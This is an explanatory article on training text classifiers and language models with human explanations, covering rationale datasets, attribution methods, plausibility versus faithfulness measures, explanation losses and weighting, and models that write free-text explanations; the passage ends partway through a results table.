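# Training models on human explanations: effects on explanation quality and fairness

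## What does it mean to train a model on human explanations?

Training on human explanations is a kind of supervised learning in which the people who label the data also give their reasons, and the model learns from both. For example, a person labeling film reviews by sentiment might label the sentence "I hate this movie" as "negative". To explain the label, they can mark the word "hate", which gives a highlight, or write a free-text explanation, such as "The writer says outright that they dislike the film". Researchers call both kinds of explanation human rationales.

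The practice goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They argued that annotators, the people who label data, already indicate what the right answer is and should also indicate why. Their annotators bolded the phrases in a movie review that gave reasons to see the film or avoid it. Marking these phrases added less time than one might expect, because annotators have to find some reasons in a review to label it anyway. Labelling and marking together took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone for three of the four annotators, and about 4.5 times as long for the fourth. The term "explanation-based learning" refers to a different method from the 1980s, in which a program reasons from a formal theory of its domain, such as the rules of chess, to work out which features of an example matter.

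### Highlights, sentences and the main datasets

A highlight can contain only words from the text. That is enough for "I hate this movie", but many labels depend on something the text leaves out. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected reasons for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult who "holds a stick" and the other describes an adult walking away "empty-handed". The annotator explained that holding a stick involves using one's hands, which no selection of words from the two sentences states. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gathered both highlights and sentences for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, where the missing information is usually common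 knowledge. For some labels, there is nothing to highlight. In the hate speech dataset built for *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), annotators gave no highlights for normal posts, since a post is labeled normal because it contains no abuse.

| Dataset | Collected by | Task | Size | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Zaidan and colleagues | Positive or negative review | 1,800 reviews with rationales | Highlights, between eight and nine per review |
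| e-SNLI | Camburu and colleagues | Relation between two sentences | About 569,000 pairs | Highlights and sentences |
| CoS-E | Rajani and colleagues | Commonsense questions | 8,560 questions, 10,962 in a later version | Highlights and sentences |
| HateXplain | Mathew and colleagues | Hateful, offensive or normal post | 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab | Highlights, plus the group the post targets |

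In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted 65 such collections, including some with structured explanations such as chains of facts. They also describe problems with quality. In the later version of CoS-E, the same irrelevant remark about rivers and valleys is given as the explanation for 529 different questions, probably by a single annotator. Camburu and colleagues took more care. Their software rejected explanations that merely copied the input, and they had annotators redo the 11% that followed an uninformative template, but they still judged nearly 10% of the final explanations to be wrong or incomplete.

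A less obvious weakness of highlights is that they depend on the instructions given to annotators. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, whereas *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) asked them to click on all the words that showed evidence for their label. If "great" occurs twice in a review and the annotator marks it only once, a comparison with the highlight will wrongly penalize a model that used the other occurrence.

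Annotators also disagree, so one may mark "hate" and another "hate this movie". Researchers commonly settle such cases by majority vote, which *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) criticises for erasing reasonable differences over both the labels and the words. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) instead made two versions of the HateXplain highlights, one with every word that any annotator marked ("hate this movie" in the example above) and one with only the words that all of them marked ("hate").

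### Checking a finished model, or changing it

A classifier is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each label, perhaps 0.90 for "negative" and 0.10 for "positive". Training sets the numbers inside the function, called its parameters. BERT, a language model that much of this research uses, has about 110 million parameters in its standard size. The training loss measures how far off the classifier's output is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Because this loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, it doesn't favour "hate" over "movie" as the basis for the answer.

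Researchers can use human rationales after training or during it. After training, they can work out which words mattered most to the classifier's output and compare them with the words people marked. This comparison may expose a fault, but it does not change the classifier. Training on rationales lets them affect the model's parameters, for instance through an explanation loss, which is an additional penalty for the distance between the model's word scores and the human highlight.

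Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) note in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that the model needs the highlights only during training and afterwards works from the text alone. When comparing results, it matters whether a model also had explanations during testing. A model that Rajani and colleagues trained with written explanations and tested without them answered 65.5% of their development questions correctly. With human explanations at test time as well, the figure was 89.8%. Rajani and colleagues treat the higher figure as an upper limit, not a fair result, because the people who wrote those explanations had seen the right answers.

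### Three hopes and the argument that joins them

The oldest reason for training a model on human explanations is the hope that it will make better predictions. A movie review runs to several hundred words, and a learning algorithm usually needs many examples to work out which words account for the label. Zaidan and colleagues provided highlights of those words so that a model could learn the same task from less data.

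Researchers also hope for better explanations. Moderators may consult a model's word scores when deciding a borderline case, and high scores on punctuation or a username don't help them. If training shifts the scores towards the words people mark, the explanations should at least make sense to readers.

Training on human explanations could also make a model fairer. Mathew and colleagues describe classifiers that label a comment toxic just because it mentions an identity such as "gay", "black" or "muslim". Highlights on the abusive words could teach a model that naming a group is not itself offensive. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, make the case for explanations and fairness together, although their own fairness results are mixed. Fairness can also apply to the explanations themselves.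 Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, ask whether a model's word scores match human highlights equally well for posts about different groups. They treat this as a separate goal from labelling those posts equally well.

These hopes share the idea of a model that is "right for the right reasons". Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, uses the phrase for a model whose learned rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Ross borrows a parable to show how a learner can fail at this. A father stands on a motorway bridge with his son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. The boy soon says he understands, but then points to an old red Beetle, because all the sports cars had been red.

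A model of pneumonia risk learned that asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the treatment worked, but it was dangerous as a guide to who needs treatment. Spurious correlations are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task.

A sentiment classifier that relies on the praise and insults in a review, rather than on incidental features, should keep working on reviews from another website. Its explanations should look sensible because it bases its predictions on sensible evidence. A hate speech classifier that relies on relevant evidence in the same way should not flag a post just for mentioning Muslims. On this view, all three benefits come from a single change inside the model.

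Ross states openly that the argument depends on explanations faithfully describing a model's behaviour. If they do, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line too. Otherwise, training can improve the explanation without changing the decision. The argument also rests on the assumption that the words people mark are good grounds for a machine to use, but Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence that human highlights do not always contain enough information for even a highly accurate model to reach its prediction.

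### Where a model's word scores come from

It then matters how researchers find out which words a model used. Most classifiers in this research are transformers, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers, twelve in standard BERT. Each layer updates a word's vector using a mixture of all the words' vectors, and the attention weights are the proportions in that mixture. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text and classifies the text from the marker's final vector, so researchers often treat the marker's attention weights on the words as an explanation. For "I hate this movie", these weights might be 0.05, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.25.

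Attention weights are convenient because the model already computes them, but they are doubtful evidence of which words influenced its output. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "movie" already holds information from "hate", so a large weight there need not mean that "movie" itself had much influence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who introduced *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with common measures for comparing explanations, identify this mixing as the likely reason several earlier studies had found attention unreliable as an explanation.

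Attribution methods start from the model's output instead. The simplest computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a word's vector shifts slightly. Ross cautions that gradients can become too small to be informative when a text lies far from the boundary between two labels. Integrated Gradients addresses this by starting from a neutral input, moving in small steps to the real text, and averaging the gradients along the way. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results.

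SHAP uses a method from game theory to score each word. It considers adding the words in every possible order, and a word's score is the average change in the output when that word is added. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.50 for "positive" to an empty text, 0.40 to "not", 0.10 to "bad" and 0.70 to "not bad". Adding "not" first lowers the probability by 0.10 and adding it after "bad" raises it by 0.60, so its score is the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives "bad" a score of −0.05, and the two scores add up to the full rise from 0.50 to 0.70. A 23-word post has more than eight million subsets of words, so in practice the software estimates the scores from a sample.

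Ferreira and colleagues divide these methods into local techniques, which examine a single layer, and global ones, which trace influence through all the layers. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training and plays no part in shaping the model. A self-explaining model instead produces explanations as part of its normal operation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that these explanations need the same testing as any others, even if they seem more trustworthy.

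### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Most later work relies on this distinction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model actually reached the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

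To measure plausibility, researchers compare the model's word scores with a human highlight. In the "I hate this movie" example above, keeping every word that scores at least 0.20 gives the model's highlight, "hate this movie". The annotator marked only "hate". One of the model's three words is correct, so precision is 1/3, and the model's highlight includes the annotator's only word, so recall is 1. Token F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which here is 0.50.

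Intersection-over-union F1, or IOU F1, compares whole stretches of text. The two highlights share one word and cover three in total, so their overlap is 1/3. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only when the overlap exceeds 0.5, then compute an F1 score from the matches. These two don't match, so the score is 0. Talukdar and colleagues, however, use the name IOU-F1 for the overlap itself, which would be 0.33 here.

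Both measures require a cut-off score above which a word counts. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require choosing one, because it combines precision and recall across all cut-offs. It is higher when a model ranks the marked words above the rest.

Faithfulness calls for an experiment on the model. DeYoung and colleagues delete words and run the classifier again:

- comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability with the highlight removed
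- sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the highlight alone

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use the probability of the label the model originally chose. If the highlighted words drove the output, removing them should lower that probability a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should change it little, so sufficiency is best near zero or below.

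Let classifier A be the one above, and let its output depend mostly on "hate". Classifier B also gives 0.90 to "negative", but it does so because the word "movie" happened to appear mainly in negative reviews during training. The explanation it displays is nevertheless "hate". With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Word that drives the output | "hate" | "movie" |
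| Highlight it displays | "hate this movie" | "hate" |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IOU F1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 |
| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

B has perfect plausibility but does worse on both tests of faithfulness, so anyone who compared only agreement with human highlights would choose the less faithful classifier.

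Either difference can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after the supposed reasons were removed, which the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) interprets as a sign of an even less faithful explanation. Negative sufficiency is less alarming. Kamp and colleagues show a film review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" yield a higher probability of "positive" than the full text does, because the remaining words lowered that probability.

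Deletion tests can be hard to interpret because removing words can leave ungrammatical text. A classifier given "I this movie" may respond to the broken grammar as much as to the missing word, and Kamp and colleagues warn that such fragments can cause irregular behaviour. The number of words deleted also matters, since deleting three words out of four will disturb almost any model. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete as many words as people mark on average in the dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than searching for a perfectly faithful explanation.

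They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell what a model had done would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation of classifier B would point to "movie" and so score zero against the annotator's highlight. Human rationales can therefore directly teach a model what a plausible explanation looks like, but any gain in faithfulness must be indirect.

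The same problem arises with large language models that explain themselves in sentences. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), as these models become more capable, their reasoning may become more plausible without becoming more faithful. People also can't write faithful explanations in advance to train them on, because whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model decides, and that changes during training.

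## How are highlighted words turned into a training signal?

A training program receives a highlight as a list of ones and zeros. If an annotator marks "hate" in "I hate this movie", the list is (0, 1, 0, 0). The list affects the model only through the loss, and researchers have included it there in several ways. Each way restricts a different part of the model, so the same highlights can produce classifiers that rely on different words.

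### Contrast examples

Zaidan and colleagues turned highlights into extra training examples. They made several contrast examples from each review, each a copy with one highlighted phrase deleted. If the phrase was evidence for the label, a good classifier should be less sure of that label without it.

Their classifier was a support vector machine, which here gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words present in a review. A total above zero means "positive" and a total below zero means "negative". Let w be the list of weights, x the original review, v a contrast example and y the correct label, written as +1 or −1. Besides putting x on the correct side of zero, the weights now also had to satisfy

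y (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ

where w·x is the total for the original review and µ is the drop in confidence that the researchers required. An example could miss this requirement at a cost, which they set separately. For "I hate this movie", subtracting the contrast example "I this movie" leaves only the weight of "hate". Because y is −1 here, that weight must be −µ or lower, ignoring a scaling factor for the length of the text.

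With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. A classifier trained on reviews without the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on full reviews, and a classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse still.

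The unmarked text evidently contains useful evidence, and contrast examples let the classifier keep using it. They require the marked words to have a minimum influence but don't limit the influence of any other word, so "movie" can still get a large negative weight if it happens to occur mostly in bad reviews.

This classifier gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs, but in a neural network a word's effect depends on the words around it, so there is no single weight to constrain.

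### Gradient penalties

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the gradient instead. Their annotation is the reverse of a highlight, with ones for the inputs that should not matter. For "I hate this movie" it would be (1, 0, 1, 1). The loss for one example is

−log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here x_d is one of the numbers in the input, A_d is its annotation, p_k is the probability of label k and the θ_i are the model's parameters. The first term is the usual classification loss and the last is a routine penalty on large parameters. The middle term sums the squared gradients at the inputs where A_d is not 0. It raises the loss if a slight change to "movie" would change the output, but adds nothing for "hate".

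Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant inputs, because even an important word should have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When they penalised gradients inside the squares, test accuracy rose to the same level as on ordinary digits.

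This experiment suits the method unusually well because the researchers planted the false clue and could mark its exact position. When annotators highlight text, they may leave relevant words unmarked. Ross and colleagues allowed for such errors by making the penalty soft, so that a network can still use a penalised input if doing so improves accuracy enough.

The number of annotations needed was modest. On tiny images that either of two rules could classify, the network always learned the same rule, based on the colours of the corners. Penalising reliance on the corners made it learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or just 50 if every batch of training data included some of them.

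A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the word vectors in a particular training text. The penalty can therefore make the output insensitive to a slight shift in the vector for "movie" without controlling what happens when "film" replaces it. The penalty also doesn't directly require the model to use "hate". That depends on the classification loss, which rewards correct answers when few other words can affect the output.

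### The general objective

Most later methods have the same two-part structure. Ferreira and colleagues write it as

L = L_cls + λ L_expl

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_expl is the explanation loss and λ is a number that sets how much the explanation loss counts. The attribution method that supplies the word scores for the explanation loss is the guided attribution.

The training program must recompute these scores at every step and work out how each parameter affects them, which rules out slow methods. On newsgroup posts, Ross and colleagues needed 2.59 seconds for each LIME explanation and about 0.0005 seconds for each gradient. Researchers mostly guide gradients or attention weights during training and leave LIME and SHAP for checking the finished model.

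A transformer represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, each with its own gradient, and these gradients have to be combined into a single score for the word. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of explanation losses, used input × gradient, which multiplies each number in the vector by its gradient. Attention weights, which already provide one number per word, have become the most common choice.

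### Which attention weights to supervise

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. Standard BERT has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so it computes 144 sets of weights for every text. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, found little agreement among researchers on which heads to supervise. Some supervise every head in every layer, some choose a few heads, and many use only the final layer.

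Most methods use the special marker's weights on the words. In the final layer, these weights are the last chance to control what goes into the vector passed to the classifier. Mathew and colleagues supervised these weights for hate speech detection, and Eilertsen and colleagues tested another method of this kind, supervised rational attention, on the same task.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found that supervising the final layer worked better than supervising earlier ones. They then supervised each of its heads separately, ranked the heads by how much the model improved, and tried the best 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 together. Their main BERT results use three heads. Different heads have different functions, such as tracking grammar or position, and supervising only a few lets the others keep theirs.

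Ferreira and colleagues instead average the weights across heads and supervise the average. This is a looser restriction, because one head can put 0.75 on "hate" and another 0, and the average is still 0.375. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Herrewijnen and colleagues tried the average and the top three heads and saw no significant change.

All these versions restrict where the marker's attention goes in the supervised layer, but not what the vectors at those positions contain. Earlier layers have already mixed information between words, so a classifier could put nearly all its attention on "hate" and still base its answer on "movie". Ferreira and colleagues report evidence that trained models do satisfy the explanation loss in this superficial way.

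One response is to apply the loss to the output of an explanation method that covers all the layers. Attention rollout, for example, combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each original word contributed to the final vector. Changing only the last layer is then less likely to satisfy the loss.

### From ones and zeros to a target

Attention weights add up to 1, but a highlight with five marked words adds up to 5. Researchers therefore convert the highlight into a target that also adds up to 1. Stacey and colleagues normalise the highlight by dividing each value by the number of marked words. If only "hate" is marked, the target stays (0, 1, 0, 0), but if "movie" is marked too, it becomes (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

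Mathew and colleagues use a softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides each result by the total. For (0, 1, 0, 0), the powers are 1, 2.718, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.718, so the target is (0.175, 0.475, 0.175, 0.175). More than half of the target's weight is on words that the annotator did not mark. Training would penalize a classifier for putting 0.9 of its attention on "hate", because that exceeds the target of 0.475.

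The softmax target becomes even flatter in long texts. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that film reviews average 489 tokens (words or pieces of words) and their highlights average 33. A softmax over such a review puts only about 16% of the target on the marked tokens. Mathew and colleagues correct for this by dividing the values by a number called the temperature before taking the softmax. In the short example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the target for "hate" from 0.475 to 0.711.

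The softmax can also preserve some disagreement between annotators. Mathew and colleagues average the annotators' lists before applying it. If two of three people mark "hate" and the third marks "hate this movie", the average is (0, 1, 0.33, 0.33) and the target is (0.154, 0.418, 0.214, 0.214). For posts labelled normal, which have no highlights, they give every word equal weight. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) had done the same for examples that express no sentiment.

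Highlights can be produced without marking words by hand. Stacey and colleagues derived them from free-text explanations by marking every word in the input that also appears in the explanation, except very common words such as "the". From the explanation "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims", they obtained "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". Joshi and colleagues also tested highlights taken from a single word list for the whole task, such as "great" and "awful" for sentiment. Highlights from a list take much less work to produce, but they miss anything that depends on context.

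In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) doubted that 0/1 highlights make good training targets. Highlights show which words are relevant but not how relevant they are, vary between annotators, and are not made for any particular model. To test this, they trained a model on a large set of hotel reviews and used its attention weights as the target for a second model trained on a small set. The second model averaged 89.98% accuracy across three aspects of the hotels, compared with 85.22% when human highlights were the target.

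A model trained on plentiful data is seldom available for a new task, so Bao and colleagues trained a converter on tens of thousands of beer reviews to learn how highlights correspond to useful attention weights. They then used it to turn highlights on 200 hotel reviews into graded targets.

### Measuring the distance

The explanation loss measures how far the attention weights are from the target. Suppose the weights for "I hate this movie" are (0.125, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25) early in training. The table gives the loss under five common measures, where a is a word's attention weight, t is its target and n is the number of words.

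| Measure | Calculation | Softmax target | Normalised target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Average of (a − t)² | 0.006 | 0.133 |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of a − t | 0.075 | 0.313 |
| KL divergence | Sum of t × ln(t ÷ a) | 0.046 | 0.981 |
| Order loss | For each marked word, the square of any relative shortfall below the highest unmarked weight | 0 | 0 |
| Attention mass | Total a on unmarked words, divided by n | 0.156 | 0.156 |

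For the softmax target, the differences between attention and target are about −0.050, −0.100, 0.075 and 0.075. Their squares add up to 0.024, and dividing by four gives 0.006. KL divergence, taken here from the target to the attention weights, compares them by their ratios. The four words contribute 0.059, 0.113, −0.062 and −0.062, which add up to 0.046.

The measures penalise errors differently. Squared error penalises one large difference more than several small ones with the same total, whereas absolute error penalises both equally. KL divergence heavily penalises near-zero attention on a marked word. With a normalised target, it is unaffected by how attention is divided among the unmarked words, because each has a target of 0 and adds nothing to the sum.

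Order loss is already zero in the example because "hate" has more attention than any other word, whereas attention mass loss reaches zero only when all the attention is on "hate". Joshi and colleagues consider order loss useful for noisy highlights because it enforces a ranking without requiring exact values.

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested all five measures with BERT and found that none was consistently best. With DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, training with order loss failed to converge.

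### Setting λ

An untrained classifier with two labels gives each a probability of about 0.5, so its classification loss is about 0.7. Whether the explanation loss has any effect alongside this loss depends on λ and the chosen measure. The next table shows how much of the total loss comes from the explanation term, using the softmax target from the example.

| λ | Mean squared error × λ | Share of total | KL divergence × λ | Share of total |
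|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | under 1% | 0.046 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.09 | 11% | 0.70 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 46% | 4.6 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | about 90% | 46 | over 98% |

When λ is 1, training with mean squared error is almost the same as training on labels alone. When λ is 1,000, the easiest way to reduce the total loss is to match the highlights, even if the model predicts the wrong labels. Ross and colleagues found that too large a λ₁ left their network no better than guessing.

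The same λ can thus be weak with one measure and overwhelming with another. Stacey and colleagues found 1.0 best for BERT, but they sum the squared errors instead of averaging them and use the normalised target. In the example, that gives a loss of 0.53, close to the classification loss. Mathew and colleagues chose 100 and used cross-entropy, which equals KL divergence plus a constant. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.31, but 1.27 of that is the constant, which would remain even if attention matched the target perfectly. The constant doesn't affect training because it doesn't change with the parameters, so the size of a loss is only a rough guide to how strongly it affects training.

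Text length can also affect the size of the loss. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that, on an untrained BERT, KL divergence was about 0.085 for both short social media posts and long film reviews. Mean squared error was 0.0007 for the posts but 0.0000008 for the reviews, because when attention is spread over hundreds of tokens, the differences being squared are tiny. With mean squared error, a λ that suited the posts would be almost 900 times too small for the reviews.

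To remove these differences of scale, Herrewijnen and colleagues divide the initial classification loss by the initial explanation loss and multiply the explanation loss by the result. In the example, the factor would be about 117 for mean squared error and 15 for KL divergence. Both losses then start out equal when λ is 1. They still had to tune λ, and its best value followed no general rule. For BERT with mean squared error on film reviews, the best λ fell from 61.4 with 100 training examples to 0.1 with all 1,472. With KL divergence, it fell from 7.56 to 0.28 at 500 examples, then rose to 11.2.

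Researchers usually tune λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Ross and colleagues warn against this when the held-out data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, because the model that relies on the false clue scores best and tuning favours a λ near zero. They recommend raising λ until the two losses are of similar size, and found that setting it ten times too high or too low made little difference.

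Ferreira and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed λ with a limit on the explanation loss, set close to the lowest value the model could reach when trained on that loss alone. They then minimised the classification loss subject to this limit. This guarantees a close match to the highlights if training succeeds, whereas a fixed λ lets the model match them less closely in exchange for better classification.

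### Predicting the highlight

A model can also learn to predict which words an annotator would mark. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) treated highlights as noisy evidence about the right parameters, assuming that an annotator knows those parameters and tends to mark words that matter under them. They then trained the model by looking for parameters that make both the labels and the highlights likely. This method doesn't need contrast examples, which are hard to make for some kinds of data. For example, Zaidan and colleagues had pointed out that the crossing lines distinguish an 8 from a 0, but that there is no obvious way to delete them from an image without creating new shapes.

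In neural models, the usual approach adds a second output head. (An output head is a small final layer that produces a prediction, and is unrelated to an attention head.) The two output heads share an encoder, the large part of the network that turns words into vectors. One head predicts the label and the other gives each word a probability of being in the highlight. *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (2021) trains both with the loss

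−log p(y | x) − Σ_j log p(r_j | x)

where y is the correct label for text x and r_j records whether the annotator marked word j. Suppose the second head gives "I hate this movie" the probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.3). The correct answers, unmarked, marked, unmarked and unmarked, then have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highlight part of the loss is 0.91. Unlike attention weights, these probabilities do not need to add up to 1, so the highlight needs no conversion.

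The approach also works when only some examples have highlights. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021) applies the label loss to every example and the highlight loss only to those that have them. The model's second head also receives the predicted label, since the words that support "negative" differ from those that support "positive". Masked rationale prediction, a related method for hate speech detection, trains a model to fill in hidden parts of highlights before training it to predict the labels.

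The shared encoder is the only connection between the two heads. To predict highlights well, the encoder must represent which words people would mark, but the label head need not use that information. The label could depend on "movie" while the second head correctly marks "hate". The model's highlights are predictions of what an annotator would mark, and they could be perfectly accurate even if the label depended on other words.

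Some models use their predicted highlights to weight the text before producing an answer. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) introduced the first neural classifier to use rationales. The classifier predicts whether each sentence in a document supports a positive label, supports a negative label or is neutral. It then multiplies each sentence's vector by the larger of the two support probabilities and adds up the results to represent the document, so a sentence with a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) similarly multiplies each word's vector by its highlight probability before answering yes-or-no questions, but its model also keeps an unweighted summary of the text. In both models, low-scoring text can still contribute to the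 answer.

### Selecting words before classifying

A select-then-predict pipeline removes the unselected text. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), a selector reads the whole text and outputs a mask of ones and zeros, and a separate predictor chooses the label using only the words marked with a one. If the selector outputs (0, 1, 0, 0) for "I hate this movie", the predictor receives only "hate".

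Tao Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016 without human highlights. Their selector learned from the labels alone, with a penalty for choosing too many words. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) replaces that penalty with a loss for differing from the human highlight, again multiplied by a weight like λ. It also replaces each unselected word with a standard mask vector, as in BERT's original training, so that the predictor's input resembles the input used in that training rather than a sentence with missing words.

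Training the two parts together is difficult because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. A slight change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the selection unchanged. For some of their models, DeYoung and colleagues used REINFORCE, which samples random selections and makes those that lead to a low loss more probable. Human highlights allow a simpler approach. In another of their pipelines, one model learns from highlights to pick out sentences, and a second model, which shares no parameters with the first, learns to classify from the selected sentences.

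Unlike the other methods, pipelines guarantee that the predictor receives only the words the selector picks. The predictor therefore loses any useful evidence in the rest of the text, and an error by the selector can make the right answer impossible to recover. For example, if the selector passes on only "bad" from "not bad", the predictor has no evidence of the negation.

The guarantee does not cover the selector, which receives the full input. It might choose "hate" because of the word's meaning, or because "movie" later in the sentence had already made a negative label more likely. When both parts train together on the label, the selector could even learn to predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. Supervision with human highlights makes this harder, since the selection must also resemble what people marked, but it restricts only which words the selector chooses, not how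 it chooses them.

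## How are models trained to write explanations in sentences?

A model writes a free-text explanation one token at a time instead of scoring each input word. Each training record contains an input, a label and an explanation. For the running example, these could be "I hate this movie", "negative" and "The writer dislikes the film".

The model learns to predict each token of the explanation from the input and from the tokens that the annotator wrote before it. The loss for the whole explanation is

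L_tokens = −Σ_t log p(e_t | x, e_1, …, e_{t−1})

where x is the input and e_t is token number t of the explanation. Suppose a model gives the five words of "The writer dislikes the film" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is then 4.61. If the same model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the label adds only 0.11.

Explanations thus dominate the total simply because they have more tokens than labels do. To correct for this, Camburu and colleagues used a weight α:

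L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_tokens

They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy. In the example, the label would then contribute 0.06 to the loss and the explanation 1.84.

This loss rewards matching the annotator's exact words. If the model predicts "author" where the annotator wrote "writer", the loss is higher, even though the meaning is the same. The explanation depends on the word "dislikes", but the loss gives it the same weight as any other token.

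### Explanation first, answer first, or separately

A self-rationalising model is trained to output a written explanation together with its answer. Each token a language model produces can depend only on what came before it, so the order of explanation and answer matters. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the model learns to write | What the explanation can influence |
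|---|---|---|
| Explain, then answer | "The writer dislikes the film. Negative." | The answer |
| Answer, then explain | "Negative. The writer dislikes the film." | Only the model's parameters, during training |
| Two separate tasks | "Negative" after one instruction, the explanation after another | Only the model's parameters, during training |

Explaining before answering lets a model split a hard problem into steps and use each result in the next. However, the user has to wait for the explanation, and a small early mistake can lead to a wrong answer. The answer also may not depend on the explanation, because the model still has the input available when it answers. Some researchers therefore train models specifically to give faithful explanations.

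When a model gives its answer first, a mistake in the explanation can't affect the answer, and a user who wants only the answer can stop there. A model trained to answer and explain as two separate tasks can give its answer just as quickly, and Chen and colleagues report that this training is often more stable. Its answers and explanations contradict each other more often than those of a model that explains first, because it produces them in separate outputs. Chen and colleagues also report that researchers have tested explain-first training on models with over 100 billion parameters, but the other two methods only on models below 3 billion.

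A stricter design uses two networks. The first writes an explanation, and the second predicts the label from that explanation alone. The label therefore has to depend on the explanation, as in the select-then-predict pipelines for highlights, but the design doesn't restrict what the first network bases the explanation on.

### Early results with human explanations

Camburu and colleagues tested both an answer-first model and the two-network design on e-SNLI. Their annotators highlighted the essential words in each sentence pair, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. Later researchers cleaned the data further. *NILE* (2020), for instance, dropped every training example whose explanation contained either sentence in full, which left about 532,000 pairs.

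| Model | Label accuracy | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – |
| Answer, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
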